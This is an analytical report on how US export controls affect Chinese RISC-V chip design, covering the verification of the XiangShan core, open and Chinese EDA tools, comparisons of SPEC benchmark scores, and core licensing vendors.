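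The project kept the code, and the former maintainers could still download Linux, change it and install it on Russian computers. But they no longer had a say in what went into the next version, and their employers could no longer rely on having patches accepted. Refusals had started by March 2023, when Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, declined a patch from an engineer at Baikal Electronics, a Russian chip designer under sanctions, because he was not comfortable accepting work from that company.

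The EAR's exclusion for published code did not help the Russian maintainers because it does not apply to OFAC sanctions, which separately restrict dealings with a listed company, including services to it. Their case is an imperfect guide to China because companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List can still take part in public projects. Huawei's engineers, for example, continued to contribute to Linux after the company was listed in 2019. To exclude a Chinese RISC-V developer on the same legal basis as the Russians, the Treasury would have to sanction the developer's employer, which would restrict far more than the company's access to compilers.

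If it happened anyway, the company could keep its own version of GCC or Linux and merge in each public release. This would create permanent extra work, which would grow as the two versions diverged. A large company such as Alibaba could manage this more easily than a start-up with one chip.

Exclusion from RISC-V International would be slower to have an effect, because the existing specification would remain usable. Chinese teams would lose influence over later extensions, where they have only recently had success. In September 2026 上观新闻's *零的突破！中国标准用7年改写英特尔等主导历史* (2026) reported that the organisation had adopted SPMP, a method of protecting memory with a few registers in place of the usual page tables. It was the first extension initiated and led by a mainland Chinese team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which had submitted its first draft seven years earlier. The other extensions approved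 in 2026 came from foreign teams, including those of SiFive, Meta and Qualcomm. XiangShan already implements SPMP, so its developers needed the organisation's approval only if they wanted everyone else's software to support the design.

XiangShan is the hardest project for the US government to close to Chinese engineers, because the people who decide which changes to accept work in Beijing. American pressure could cut the team off from GitHub and its services, including the AI tool Copilot Autofix, which is listed as a co-author of one of the July 2026 changes. The team would then have to move its discussions and automated tests to another site, such as GitCode, which already has an up-to-date copy of the code.

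## Engineering studies: what it takes to turn open code into a chip

A company that downloads XiangShan still has to check the core, build the rest of the chip around it and produce a layout. Checking takes roughly half of a chip project's time and often misses something. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the first version back from the factory was good enough to go into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024.

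The survey had 604 participants, 320 of them on custom chips, according to Siemens EDA. Processor and AI accelerator projects, which are among the hardest chips to verify, were especially well represented. Siemens EDA also sells verification tools, so it has an interest in presenting verification as difficult. It doesn't claim to know why the success rate fell. Logic errors remain a major cause of repeat manufacturing, but firmware, power, timing and security problems also contribute. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in the 2024 survey was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and had begun to design their own. Open cores are likely to attract such companies.

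### How engineers check a core

Engineers start with a reference model, a program that works out what each instruction should do without imitating the circuit. The two main public ones for RISC-V are Sail, an executable formal version of the specification, and Spike, an older and faster simulator. Given an ADD instruction and the contents of two registers, either model computes the sum that a correct core must produce.

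Architectural tests are short programs that run on both the core and the model. Each program writes its results to an area of memory called a signature, and the test framework compares the two signatures. *Architectural Compatibility Test*, by Baum and Dockser, sets out RISC-V International's rules for these tests. The rules make Sail the default model and allow Spike where Sail doesn't yet support a feature.

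A core can pass all of these tests and still have serious bugs. Two 64-bit registers can hold 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, so no test suite can try every possible ADD. The surrounding instructions cause more trouble than the values being added. An out-of-order core might add correctly in a short test but use an old value when a load is late, the core has mispredicted a branch, and an interrupt arrives in the same cycle. Baum and Dockser call the suite "a minimal filter" and expect developers to have verified the core before they run it. A failure at that point means the developers misunderstood the architecture or left a large gap in their own checks. Imperas, which sold RISC-V verification tools before Synopsys bought it, likewise said that such suites were not a complete verification plan.

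To reach stranger situations, engineers use programs that generate long random sequences of instructions, which saves them from writing tests by hand. But OSCPU's *DiffTest 一种高效的处理器验证方法* (2021) points out that random sequences seldom reach the rarest cases without guidance. A fuzzer provides some of that guidance by recording which parts of the circuit each test exercised, keeping the tests that reached new parts, and altering them to make the next batch.

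In co-simulation, the core and the model run side by side, and a checker compares their registers each time the core completes an instruction. If the checker compared results only at the end of a long test, a wrong value might already have been overwritten, or might have caused thousands of later errors that hide the original one.

In formal proof, an engineer writes a property, such as "after an ADD, the destination register holds the sum of the sources", and a solver looks for any sequence of events that breaks it. A large out-of-order core has too many possible states for a solver to handle all at once. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, add that engineers have to write the properties by hand, which takes expertise in both formal methods and the particular core.

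Li and colleagues worked on a method in which the solver checks only one property, that a sequence of instructions and an equivalent copy of it give the same result. This finds errors that depend on what else the processor is doing, but misses an ADD that is always wrong, because both copies are wrong in the same way.

The last method is emulation, which lets engineers boot an operating system and run real applications on a model of the whole chip before it is manufactured. Emulation has to be fast because some failures appear only when finished parts interact. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a product can fail under real operating conditions even when every block is correct and software boots in emulation.

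### MinJie and the XiangShan core

The XiangShan team presented its own tools, called MinJie, at the MICRO computer architecture conference in 2022. The paper, *Towards Developing High Performance RISC-V Processors Using Agile Methodology*, covers design, verification, debugging and performance checks, and the conference's reviewers reproduced its results. The team used MinJie to build the first two generations of XiangShan. *Functional Verification for Agile Processor Development* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains more fully how the tools work.

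DiffTest, the co-simulation tool, has to allow for differences between the core and the reference model that the specification permits. For example, an operating system can give a program a new page of memory by writing an entry in the page table. In XiangShan, that write may wait in a buffer for a few cycles. If the program uses the page immediately, the core doesn't find the entry and reports a page fault, which is legal. The simpler reference model writes the entry at once, so it doesn't fault. DiffTest makes the model take the same fault, then checks that the two match from then on.

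When a design has several cores, DiffTest records every write that enters the shared memory system. If a core reads a value that differs from the model's, DiffTest checks whether another core could have written it. If so, DiffTest accepts the value and corrects the model. This lets a simple single-core model check a multicore design. Xu and colleagues also identified at least 120 fixed rules for control registers, which the specification lets designers implement in different ways.

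LightSSS, the snapshot tool, makes it faster to find the cause of an error. Engineers debug a circuit by looking at a waveform, a recording of every signal over time, but recording one slows a simulation of XiangShan to about 8.5% of its normal speed. LightSSS avoids recording the whole run by using the Linux function fork to copy the simulator at regular intervals. Linux duplicates only the pages of memory that later change, so each copy adds little overhead, and LightSSS keeps just the latest two. The copies stay idle until DiffTest finds an error, when the older one resumes and repeats the last stretch of the simulation with recording switched on. Wang and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.1% with snapshots ten seconds or more apart, and at most 1.8% with one every second.

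Xu and colleagues describe a bug that shows why both tools matter. They ran Redis, a widely used database, on a simulated dual-core XiangShan. After 168 hours and three billion clock cycles, DiffTest reported that a core had read the wrong data. LightSSS replayed the last 30,800 cycles from a snapshot in three minutes. Without the snapshot, the team might have had to repeat the week-long run. The second-level cache had mishandled two overlapping messages from the third-level cache, an error that occurred only when the messages arrived a certain interval apart.

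A 3 GHz chip runs three billion cycles a second. The team's simulation of a single-core XiangShan ran at 3.3 kHz, or 3,300 cycles a second, on eight processor threads, so booting Linux took 18 minutes. A simulation of NutShell, a much simpler core from the same group of developers, ran at 844 kHz on one thread.

Xu and colleagues also tried a fuzzer called XFUZZ on NutShell. NutShell could already run Debian Linux, but XFUZZ found 33 bugs in the processor that an older fuzzer had missed, and another 18 in the reference model. Most of the examples they list concern control registers and access rights, which ordinary programs rarely test.

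### Bugs in the core and the model

Co-simulation can't find an error that the core and its reference model share. *SimFuzz* (2026) reports 17 bugs in open RISC-V cores and their models, 14 of them new. Some were present in both XiangShan and NEMU, the XiangShan team's reference model, including one involving an AES encryption instruction.

*VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing the code directly with the written specification. It uses a language model to split the RISC-V manuals into individual rules, find the RTL that implements each rule, and judge whether the code obeys it. A second pass rechecks each suspected violation against the rest of the specification and the code. In tests on CVA6 and a March 2026 version of XiangShan's Kunminghu, it reported 217 violations, of which 148 were real. The real violations came from 73 separate bugs, 25 of them in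 XiangShan, and 42 of the 73 were new.

Nine of the XiangShan bugs were also in NEMU. Another seven concerned features that NEMU simplifies, so DiffTest never made a meaningful comparison. One of these seven could lose an interrupt. XiangShan signals a performance counter overflow for a single cycle, and the signal is lost if software writes to the relevant register in that cycle. NEMU's counters always read zero, so DiffTest copies the interrupt bit from the core into the model. This copying lets one model serve many designs, but here it hides the error.

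Another bug could affect a cloud server. A hypervisor uses an instruction to clear old address translations for one virtual machine. XiangShan compared a 16-bit identifier with a stored 14-bit one, although the specification requires the core to ignore the extra two bits. If software set either of those bits, the core found no match and kept the old translations. Only a particular series of operations would trigger this bug, and the XiangShan team has fixed it. The fuzzer DiveFuzz didn't find it in 24 hours, or any of the other 41 new bugs, but it did find four known bugs that VSpector had missed.

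These results don't mean that XiangShan is unusually poor. CVA6, a smaller and older design, accounted for 48 of the 73 bugs. Commercial cores have bugs too, though outsiders have fewer chances to find them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Two Stage Hardware Fuzzer TU Darmstadt* reports that a fuzzer from the Technical University of Darmstadt found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the commercial BA51-H core extension and five in open cores. But the buyer of a licensed core has a supplier who must deal with such problems, while a company using XiangShan has to follow the fixes itself and decide which version is safe to manufacture.

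The VSpector study matters for export policy because it gave researchers at Renmin University in Beijing a useful second check on a server-class core at low cost and without any commercial verification package. The study used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and cost $909 in model fees, about $541 of it for XiangShan. The researchers had to inspect the reports by hand, and nobody knows how many bugs the system missed.

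### Public and commercial verification tools

| Task | Public tools | Commercial tools | What the commercial tools add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Verilator | VCS (Synopsys), Xcelium (Cadence), Questa (Siemens) | Unknown signal values and detailed gate timing |
| Comparison with a model | DiffTest with NEMU or Spike | ImperasDV (Synopsys) | A separately developed model and paid support |
| Formal proof | riscv-formal, SymbiYosys | VC Formal (Synopsys), Jasper (Cadence), Questa formal tools (Siemens) | Greater capacity and ready-made checks |
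| Fast execution | DiffTest's FPGA version | ZeBu (Synopsys), Palladium (Cadence), Veloce (Siemens) | Room for a whole large chip, with good debugging |

ImperasDV does much the same job as DiffTest. It runs a core beside a reference model and compares them as instructions complete, including when interrupts arrive. A XiangShan user would mainly gain an independent reference model, since the XiangShan team wrote both its core and NEMU and could misread the specification the same way in both. Spike offers some of that independence for free, but shares some of NEMU's simplifications, including counters that always read zero. DiffTest's advantage is that a company can change its rules and probes to suit a modified core without waiting for a supplier.

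The public tools for formal proof are much weaker. *Functional ISS-Driven Verification of Superscalar RISC-V Processors* (2024) notes that riscv-formal covers only the basic integer, multiplication and compressed instructions, which leaves out the vector and hypervisor features that RVA23 requires. Free tools can be useful for small designs. *Flexing RISC-V Instruction Subset Processors to Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a library of hardware blocks for the basic 32-bit instructions, all formally verified with SymbiYosys. Commercial formal tools can handle larger blocks, but they still require experts who know what to prove.

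The XiangShan team uses commercial products as well as free ones. Its *VCS Simulation Introduction* explains how to run the core in Synopsys's simulator, though LightSSS doesn't work there. The team's *DiffTest-H* (2025) puts the core on Cadence's Palladium emulator or an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, while a server runs the reference model. At 1 MHz, a typical emulator speed, the three billion cycles that exposed the cache bug would take 50 minutes.

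FPGAs are a cheaper substitute for emulators. *FERIVer* (2025) describes a low-cost system for checking RISC-V cores on an FPGA, and *TurboFuzz* (2025) runs the fuzzer itself on the FPGA, which avoids the delay of sending each test from a computer. But a large chip has to be split across many FPGAs, and engineers can see fewer of its internal signals than on an emulator. FERIVer runs on chips from AMD, an American company, so engineers who switch to it from an emulator are still dependent on an American supplier.

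The American start-up Ferrite Engineering released EDACrux, a newer set of free tools, in August 2026. *Martin Fink’s Ferrite Engineering Lifts the Lid on 'Schrödinger's Instruction'* (De Vile, 2026) describes a waveform viewer, a browser for circuit diagrams, a dashboard for code warnings, and a manager for repeated test runs. If a core has a standard set of monitoring signals called RVFI, the viewer can also list the instructions the core has completed and check them automatically against the RISC-V specification. EDACrux makes bugs easier to find and understand, but it isn't a simulator, a test generator or an emulator, and losing it would be an inconvenience. Being free of charge doesn't by itself make the tools "published" under US export rules.

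### Basilisk and the limits of open layout tools

Basilisk, the Linux-capable chip made entirely from open designs with open tools, is the best evidence of what free layout software can do. Sauter and colleagues used Yosys to turn the RTL into logic gates and OpenROAD to place and connect them. The 34 mm² chip has the equivalent of 2.7 million simple gates. Counting only logic gates, it is 4.8 times the size of the largest of the four earlier open-tool chips that the researchers compare it with.

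The researchers had to improve the tools first. Yosys couldn't read industrial SystemVerilog well, so they wrote a new front end for it. The new front end and better optimisation cut the logic area from 1.8 to 1.1 million gate equivalents and raised the estimated clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz. Adjustments to OpenROAD reduced the die from 39 to 34 mm². Placing and connecting the gates took about a day on one server. The team then reused the setup for a small microcontroller, which took less than an hour.

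Basilisk runs at only 62 MHz, but most of that slowness seems to come from its old 130-nanometre process rather than from the open-source tools used to design it. To compare chips made on different processes, Sauter and colleagues count how many gates a signal would pass through in one clock cycle. The count is 51 for Basilisk and 46 for a related chip that some of the same researchers built with commercial tools, a difference of about a tenth. The comparison is rough because the two chips aren't identical. Basilisk's CVA6 core has reached 1.7 GHz on a 22-nanometre process.

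The penalty would probably be larger at 7 or 5 nanometres. The most basic obstacle is that leading foundries, unlike IHP, disclose their design rules and gate libraries only under confidentiality agreements. Developers of open tools can practise on ASAP7, an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process, but no factory makes chips with it.

Physical design is also harder. Narrower wires have higher resistance, so a signal can spend more time in the wires than in the gates, and the layout tool has to predict this delay before it has drawn the wires. If the factory uses multipatterning, the tool must also assign each wire to a printing step and keep neighbouring wires far enough apart. Each cycle of a 3 GHz processor lasts a third of a nanosecond, compared with 16 nanoseconds in Basilisk, and engineers must show that every path is fast enough across many combinations of temperature, voltage and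 manufacturing variation.

Size adds to the difficulty. At four transistors per simple gate, Basilisk is equivalent to about 11 million transistors. The 200 mm² server processor in the earlier example could have up to 18 billion. Engineers would lay out one core and copy it 64 times, but at that count each core's share of the chip would still have about 26 times as many transistors as Basilisk.

Before manufacturing a chip, a foundry also requires final checks of the layout's geometry and timing, known as sign-off. It supplies rule files for specific checking programs and qualifies specific tools for each process. Even if a free tool produced an excellent 7-nanometre layout, the foundry would still have to accept its results, or the designer would have to use a commercial tool for the final checks.

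### What Chinese EDA firms can replace

China has several EDA companies, whose products are more advanced for some design steps than for others. Empyrean, the best known, is strongest in tools for analogue chips and display panels. The United States added it to the Entity List in December 2024. UniVista and X-Epic focus on verification and sell simulators, debuggers and emulation hardware. Giga Design Automation works on the placement and routing of digital chips, where Synopsys and Cadence are strongest.

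The XiangShan project provides some evidence that Chinese verification hardware is in practical use. A change by klin02, *feat(fpga_diff): support BOOM with shared AXI width (#192)*, shows that the project's public scripts for running DiffTest on FPGAs support both AMD's Vivado software and UVHS, UniVista's verification system. The scripts show that the team has adapted its work to UVHS, but not how much of a server chip the system can hold or how it compares with Palladium. Such systems also need large FPGAs, a market that AMD leads.

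The evidence is weaker for layout. A list of products doesn't show how well they work at 7 nanometres. To judge that, an outsider would need the speed, area and running time for a known design, as reported for Basilisk, and preferably working chips as well. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that partners had completed a 7-nanometre test chip and received a 5-nanometre AI chip, but didn't name the tools used for the layouts. As of December 2026, this evidence doesn't establish that a full set of Chinese tools can produce a competitive 7-nanometre processor, although Chinese firms sell tools for many of the individual steps.

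### Which steps still depend on American firms

Nobody in the United States can stop a Chinese company from checking XiangShan's RTL, because Verilator, DiffTest, NEMU, Spike and Sail are public, Chinese researchers develop several of the best additions, and XiangShan's own team works in Beijing. Without ImperasDV or VCS, the company would lose some independent checks and convenience, but it could make up for much of this with more engineers, servers and time.

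Emulating the complete chip creates a dependency on the United States, because the three leading suppliers are under its jurisdiction. One of them, Siemens, is German, but its EDA business is largely the former Mentor Graphics, which is based in the United States. A Chinese company could buy from UniVista or build its own FPGA system, probably with AMD chips. Without either, it could still manufacture the processor, but it would do less testing with real software and be more likely to have to pay for a second version. Emulators it already owns would keep working for a time, but repairs and new software could require a licence.

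The strongest dependency is on layout and sign-off tools for 7 nanometres and below, where there is no practical public alternative and the Chinese one is unproven. Most of these tools need no export licence for an ordinary civilian customer when a foundry outside China will make the chip, but Washington showed in 2025 that it could change this at short notice. A designer who lost access halfway through a project would have to move the layout to another tool, persuade the foundry to accept it, and repeat the timing and geometry checks. Chinese suppliers have a better chance of providing a replacement at 28 nanometres, where the rules are simpler and speeds are lower.

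## Performance tests: how close open cores come to licensed ones

If XiangShan is as fast as the best licensed cores, a Chinese company loses little when SiFive can't sell to it. Going by scores on a common test, XiangShan roughly matches Chinese commercial cores and does a quarter to a third less work per clock cycle than the fastest licensed design. But most of these scores come from simulations or vendors, and XiangShan's best score assumes a much higher clock speed than its cores reach in SpacemiT's V100.

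### What a SPEC score measures

SPEC, an industry consortium, publishes sets of real programs for testing processors. RISC-V designers most often quote SPECint2006, which has twelve programs that work mainly with whole numbers, including a compiler, a file compressor and a chess player. For each program, the tester divides the time an old reference machine took by the time the new processor takes. The score is the geometric mean of the twelve ratios:

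score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₂)^(1/12)

If the reference machine needed 9,000 seconds for a program and the new processor needs 200, the ratio is 45. Dividing the final score by the clock speed gives points per GHz, a rough measure of how much work a core does in each cycle. Engineers can use it to compare designs before anyone has made a chip. The Chinese industry treats 15 points per GHz as the minimum for high-performance computing, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026).

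SPEC replaced its CPU2006 test in 2017 and has now replaced the 2017 version too, as ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* reports. Designers still quote CPU2006 scores, partly to compare them with older ones, but they have had twenty years to tune cores and compilers for the same programs.

### Why simulated and measured scores differ

The XiangShan team gets most of its scores by simulating the RTL. In a GitHub discussion, *Question about SPEC2006 Evaluation in Bi-Weekly Report Dated 20231127*, a developer said that the team simulates the whole core and its caches in Verilator and uses DRAMsim3 to simulate the delay of the memory chips. In February 2024 the project had no detailed instructions for outsiders to reproduce the scores.

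Simulating the whole test this way is impractical. A program that runs for ten minutes on a 3 GHz chip takes 1.8 trillion cycles, which would need about 17 years at the 3.3 kHz of the team's earlier single-core simulation. The team therefore uses SimPoint, a method that finds the repeating phases of a program and picks a short stretch to represent each. The team simulates only those stretches and weights the results to estimate performance on the whole program, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the stretches were chosen.

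A simulation counts cycles, so Wang and colleagues had to assume a clock speed for Kunminghu. They chose 3 GHz, but the simulation could not show whether a manufactured core would run that fast. They modelled two channels of DDR4-3200 memory with a realistic delay of 70 nanoseconds, but their single core had both channels and a 16 MB cache to itself. In a server chip, it would share them with dozens of other cores.

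The compiler also affects the score. Kunminghu's rose from 44.00 to 49.96, or by 14%, when Wang and colleagues added compiler optimisations. The effect is similar on real chips. An independent tester's site, jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2017 Rate*, gives Amazon's Graviton 5 server processor 9.10 points with ordinary settings. The score rises to 9.89 if the compiler optimises each program as a whole and the programs use a faster memory allocator. (These are SPECint2017 scores, which use a different scale.)

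Testing a real chip establishes its clock speed, but other factors can still affect its score. Amazon's Graviton 3 and 3E have the same Arm core, and jia.je lists both at 2.6 GHz, yet the 3E scored 18% higher with the same compiler settings. Both are cloud machines, whose results can fluctuate. A difference of a few per cent between two cores measured by different testers therefore means very little.

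### XiangShan's scores from 2022 to 2026

According to XiangShan's documentation, its first-generation 28-nanometre chip, Yanqihu, reached 1.3 GHz and had a measured score of over 7 points at 1 GHz with slow DDR4-1600 memory.

Nanhu, the second generation, has both simulated and measured scores. In simulation it reached 16.94 on SPECint2006 at an assumed 2 GHz, or about 8.5 points per GHz. The team received test chips of a version called Nanhu V2 in April 2023 and measured about 10 points per GHz at 2.5 GHz. Both the clock speed and the score per GHz were higher than in the simulation. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference or say whether the 10 points refer to the integer programs. They may have measured a different version or used other settings.

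Kunminghu's simulated score of 44.00 at 3 GHz is 14.7 points per GHz, or 16.7 with the compiler optimisations. Wang and colleagues call most of the design's features comparable to those of Arm's Neoverse N2, but give no SPEC score for the N2. Alibaba's Yitian 710 server processor already uses the N2, according to jia.je, so a core as good as the N2 would match one that a Chinese cloud company already has. Arm has since released the faster N3 and V3.

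In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a score of 16.5 points per GHz. An article on its website, *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026), calls this "measured performance" but doesn't mention a chip or give a clock speed, manufacturing process or memory type, so it is safer to treat the figure as simulated. It is slightly below the 16.7 that the team reported for Kunminghu in 2024. Three months later, 虎嗅网 put China's open high-performance core at 14.78, close to the 2024 score without the extra optimisations. The compiler may explain much of the gap between the two 2026 figures. If so, XiangShan's work per cycle has improved little since 2024.

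The next version, Kunminghu V3, might change that. Its target is roughly 22 points per GHz, according to a comment in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on a defence forum. A forum comment is weak evidence, and the core may not reach the target.

### The same core at 2 GHz and 3 GHz

Suppose two companies use the same core, which scores 15 points per GHz. One has its chip made on an older process and reaches 2 GHz, while the other uses a newer process and reaches 3 GHz:

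- 2 GHz chip: 15 × 2 = 30 points
- 3 GHz chip: 15 × 3 = 45 points

A program that takes 300 seconds on the first chip takes 200 on the second. To match the second chip at 2 GHz, the first company would need a core that scores 22.5 points per GHz, which is 50% more than its current core and slightly more than the best licensed core in the table below.

In practice, performance rises a little less than clock speed, because memory doesn't speed up with the processor. A 70-nanosecond memory delay lasts 140 cycles at 2 GHz and 210 at 3 GHz. In jia.je's results, a desktop version of Intel's Golden Cove core at 5.5 GHz has 2.1 times the clock speed of a server version at 2.6 GHz but scores only 1.96 times as high, although the two also have different caches and memory.

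The Kunminghu cores in SpacemiT's V100, a real chip, run at up to 2.1 GHz on a 12-nanometre process, according to ServerNews. If they keep the simulated 14.7 to 16.7 points per GHz, they will score between 31 and 35, which is 30% below the 44 to 50 expected at the 3 GHz that Wang and colleagues assumed.

The core's design or layout matters as well as the process, because SpacemiT's own X100 cores reach 2.4 GHz on the same chip. But a newer process would probably raise both speeds, so American foundry rules can slow down a Chinese processor even when its designers are free to choose any core.

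### XiangShan beside commercial cores

In *RISC-V Breakthrough* (2025), SpacemiT claimed that the X100 scores more than 9 points per GHz at 2.5 GHz. The X100 is partly based on open code. Tom's Hardware's *China's SpacemiT develops 64-core RISC-V datacenter CPU* describes the V100 as largely based on Alibaba's public C910 design and compares its single-thread speed to that of outdated Intel Xeon and AMD Opteron chips. A Kunminghu core at 2.1 GHz should be about 40% faster than an X100 at 2.4 GHz.

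Other Chinese vendors claim higher scores. StarFive launched its Dubhe-100 server core in August 2026 with 15 points per GHz, according to DoNews' AI-written brief *赛昉发布国内首款可交付服务器级RISC-V CPU内核昉·天枢-100* (2026). Comparisons with Arm are evidently loose, since StarFive compares this core with the Cortex-A78, a phone core, while the XiangShan team compares a core with nearly the same score with the Neoverse N2. 虎嗅网 reports that at least five Chinese vendors have reached 15 points, some of them 16 to 18, with clock speeds above 3.4 GHz.

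The highest score is about 22, for Ascalon, from the North American company Tenstorrent. The forum comment on Kunminghu V3 attributes this figure to Tenstorrent. Design & Reuse's *China’s tech self-sufficiency drive reaches new milestone with powerful RISC-V chips* (2026) describes Alibaba's XuanTie C950, also launched in March 2026, as "said to be the most powerful of its kind globally", but gives no score. The article is a repost from the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Lilly gives a clock speed of 2 GHz for the P870-D cores in SiFive's server, but no score.

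| Core | Points per GHz (SPEC CPU2006) | Clock | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiangShan Yanqihu | Over 7 | 1 GHz in the test | Measured on a chip by the developers | XiangShan |
| XiangShan Nanhu | 8.5 | 2 GHz | Simulated | Wang and colleagues |
| XiangShan Nanhu V2 | About 10 | 2.5 GHz | Measured on a chip by the developers | Wang and colleagues |
| XiangShan Kunminghu | 14.7 to 16.7 | 3 GHz | Simulated | Wang and colleagues |
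| XiangShan, March 2026 | 16.5 | Not given | Unclear, probably simulated | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| SpacemiT X100 | Over 9 | 2.5 GHz | Vendor's claim | SpacemiT |
| StarFive Dubhe-100 | 15 | Not given | Vendor's claim | DoNews |
| Tenstorrent Ascalon | About 22 | Not given | Vendor's claim, second-hand | *Chinese semiconductor thread II* |
| SiFive P870-D | Not given | 2 GHz | Clock of a working server | Lilly |
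| Alibaba XuanTie C950 | Not given | Not given | No score in the report | Design & Reuse |
| Arm Neoverse V3 | Other scale: 9.10 in total on SPECint2017 | 3.3 GHz | Measured independently | jia.je |

If these figures are accurate, Ascalon scores a third higher than XiangShan, which has 16.5 points, and about a fifth higher than the best Chinese commercial cores. A Chinese company that lost access to Ascalon would notice the difference, but it would lose about as much speed if it had to make a chip that ran at 2 GHz instead of the planned 3 GHz. It could also license a Chinese core instead of using XiangShan, so the United States gains even less by withholding an American one.

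The comparison is incomplete without SiFive's and Andes's fastest cores, and a fair test of those would need scores measured under the same settings. Fu and colleagues ran such a test on open cores. They put the C910, the CVA6 and an improved CVA6 called CVA6S+ into the same surrounding chip design, using the same 22-nanometre process and the same tools, and found that the CVA6S+ was 34.4% faster than the CVA6. Outsiders could repeat this with a SiFive core only if SiFive gave them its confidential RTL.

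Chinese designers are probably further behind the best Arm cores. In jia.je's tests, the Neoverse V3 scored 68% higher than the newer of two Huawei Kunpeng 920 server processors, and more than twice as high as Loongson's 3C6000S, a Chinese chip with its own instruction set. Neither Chinese chip uses RISC-V, but they show what Chinese server makers have achieved in silicon.

### Independent tests of RISC-V chips

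Independent researchers have mostly tested RISC-V chips on scientific programs. In *Great Expectations*, Nassyr, Chawla and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of RISC-V hardware with Nvidia's Arm-based Grace processor at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. They tested SiFive's X280 core, SpacemiT's K1 and K3 chips, and the SG2044, a server processor from the Chinese company Sophon with T-Head's C920v2 cores. The programs included linear algebra, Fourier transforms and memory speed tests. Vector instructions significantly sped up the RISC-V chips, but each implementation had its own problems, and the researchers still see hurdles before RISC-V becomes a mainstay of scientific computing.

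The K3 is the most relevant of the four because it has the same X100 cores as the V100. In *The MilkV Jupiter 2/SpacemiT K3*, Carmo (2026) describes a small computer built around the K3, which he received for free and used for almost three weeks. He calls it "on paper" the first RISC-V board that didn't feel like a science project.

Sophon's earlier SG2042, announced in 2023, was the first widely available RISC-V processor with a high core count. According to *Investigations of multi-socket high core count RISC-V for HPC workloads* (2025), each of its 64 cores was a considerable improvement on other RISC-V hardware, but the processor as a whole struggled to match the Intel-compatible chips common in supercomputing.

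None of these tests covers Kunminghu, which reached a commercial server chip only in October 2026. The first independent SPEC run on a V100 will be better evidence than all the simulated scores, provided the tester uses its Kunminghu cores, not its X100 cores.

虎嗅网 reports better results for unnamed Chinese RISC-V processors. It says they reached 90% of the speed of comparable Intel-compatible chips in video coding and 96% of the speed of comparable Arm chips. In encryption, they were 1.88 times as fast as the Intel-compatible chips and 1.67 times as fast as the Arm chips. These figures are hard to use without the names of the chips or the testers. A processor with special encryption circuits can also do very well on the encryption test while being slow at everything else.

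### Products built on XiangShan

The V100 is the best-documented commercial product with XiangShan cores, although most of its cores are X100s. In 2024, Wang and colleagues also listed a 28-nanometre chip with several kinds of processor, a 12-nanometre chip for AI video monitoring, a server processor at 7 or 12 nanometres, and a 7-nanometre controller for data-centre networking. They didn't name the products or say how far along these four were, but they did report that partners had already completed a 7-nanometre test chip and a 5-nanometre AI chip.

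More companies have used XiangShan since then. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported from the March forum that several had developed their own chips from it, again without naming them. The academy says XiangShan is in use in AI, cloud computing and industrial control. None of these accounts gives the number of chips sold, whereas Alibaba claims shipments of over six billion for its XuanTie family, according to 贾丽. XiangShan is therefore a credible starting point for a product, but there is no public record of its mass production.

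### What a SPEC score leaves out

A single-core score doesn't measure how well many cores work together. In a server processor, cores compete for memory and have to keep their caches consistent so that one core doesn't use an old copy of data that another has changed. The SG2042 shows that good individual cores don't guarantee a competitive chip. In 贾丽's report, Rong Zhicheng of RiVAI lists the on-chip network and the memory system among the things that decide a product's performance. XiangShan's on-chip network was unfinished in 2024, but by March 2026 the academy was presenting it as the world's first open-source design of its kind. The V100 also supports servers with two processors, or 92 cores in total, and a SPEC run on one core doesn't test the connection between the processors.

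The scores also omit vector work, because Wang and colleagues compiled the SPEC programs without RISC-V's vector instructions. Kunminghu's four vector units therefore contributed nothing to its 44 points. RISC-V lets the same vector program run on chips with registers of different lengths, but doesn't guarantee that it will run fast. The export limits in 3E002 depend heavily on vector and floating-point performance, so SPECint2006 can't show how an open core compares with a licensed one in the area that the United States controls most tightly.

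AI performance depends even more on special circuits. *RISC-V and Machine Learning* (Keshri, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes added instructions that made softmax, one step in a language model, 162.7 times as fast while increasing the circuit area by about 1%. Two processors with the same SPEC score can therefore perform very differently on AI programs.

Checking reliability takes longer and different tests than measuring performance. SPEC checks that each program gives the right answer, but a core can pass and still have a rare fault like XiangShan's hypervisor bug. Data-centre customers also expect a processor to detect and correct memory errors and to keep running when a part fails. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese RISC-V companies are gradually adding these features.

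Vendor support can affect a chip's speed. A vendor that has already laid out its core on the customer's chosen process can tell the customer which settings reach the advertised clock speed. A company working alone from XiangShan's public code might have to accept a lower clock speed or spend longer on the layout.

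## Company accounts: who sells cores and design services, and to whom

Andes, the Taiwanese core vendor, earned only about $10 million in China in 2024. SiFive doesn't publish its Chinese sales. Chinese companies spend far more on design services, but much of that money goes to VeriSilicon, which is based in Shanghai. Foreign governments can therefore probably cut off only a small part of what Chinese designers buy directly. They have more influence over the American tools and designs that Chinese suppliers depend on.

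### What a customer pays for

The chip industry calls a ready-made circuit design "IP", short for intellectual property, and a processor core is one kind of IP. VeriSilicon (芯原股份) sells other kinds, such as graphics and video processors, and its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), describes the terms. The customer pays part of a licence fee on signing the contract and the rest on delivery. VeriSilicon hands over the design files, a description of what they do, and a manual for building them into a chip, then provides a year of technical support, which the customer can extend. Once the chip is on sale, the customer reports its sales, usually every quarter, and pays a royalty on each unit.

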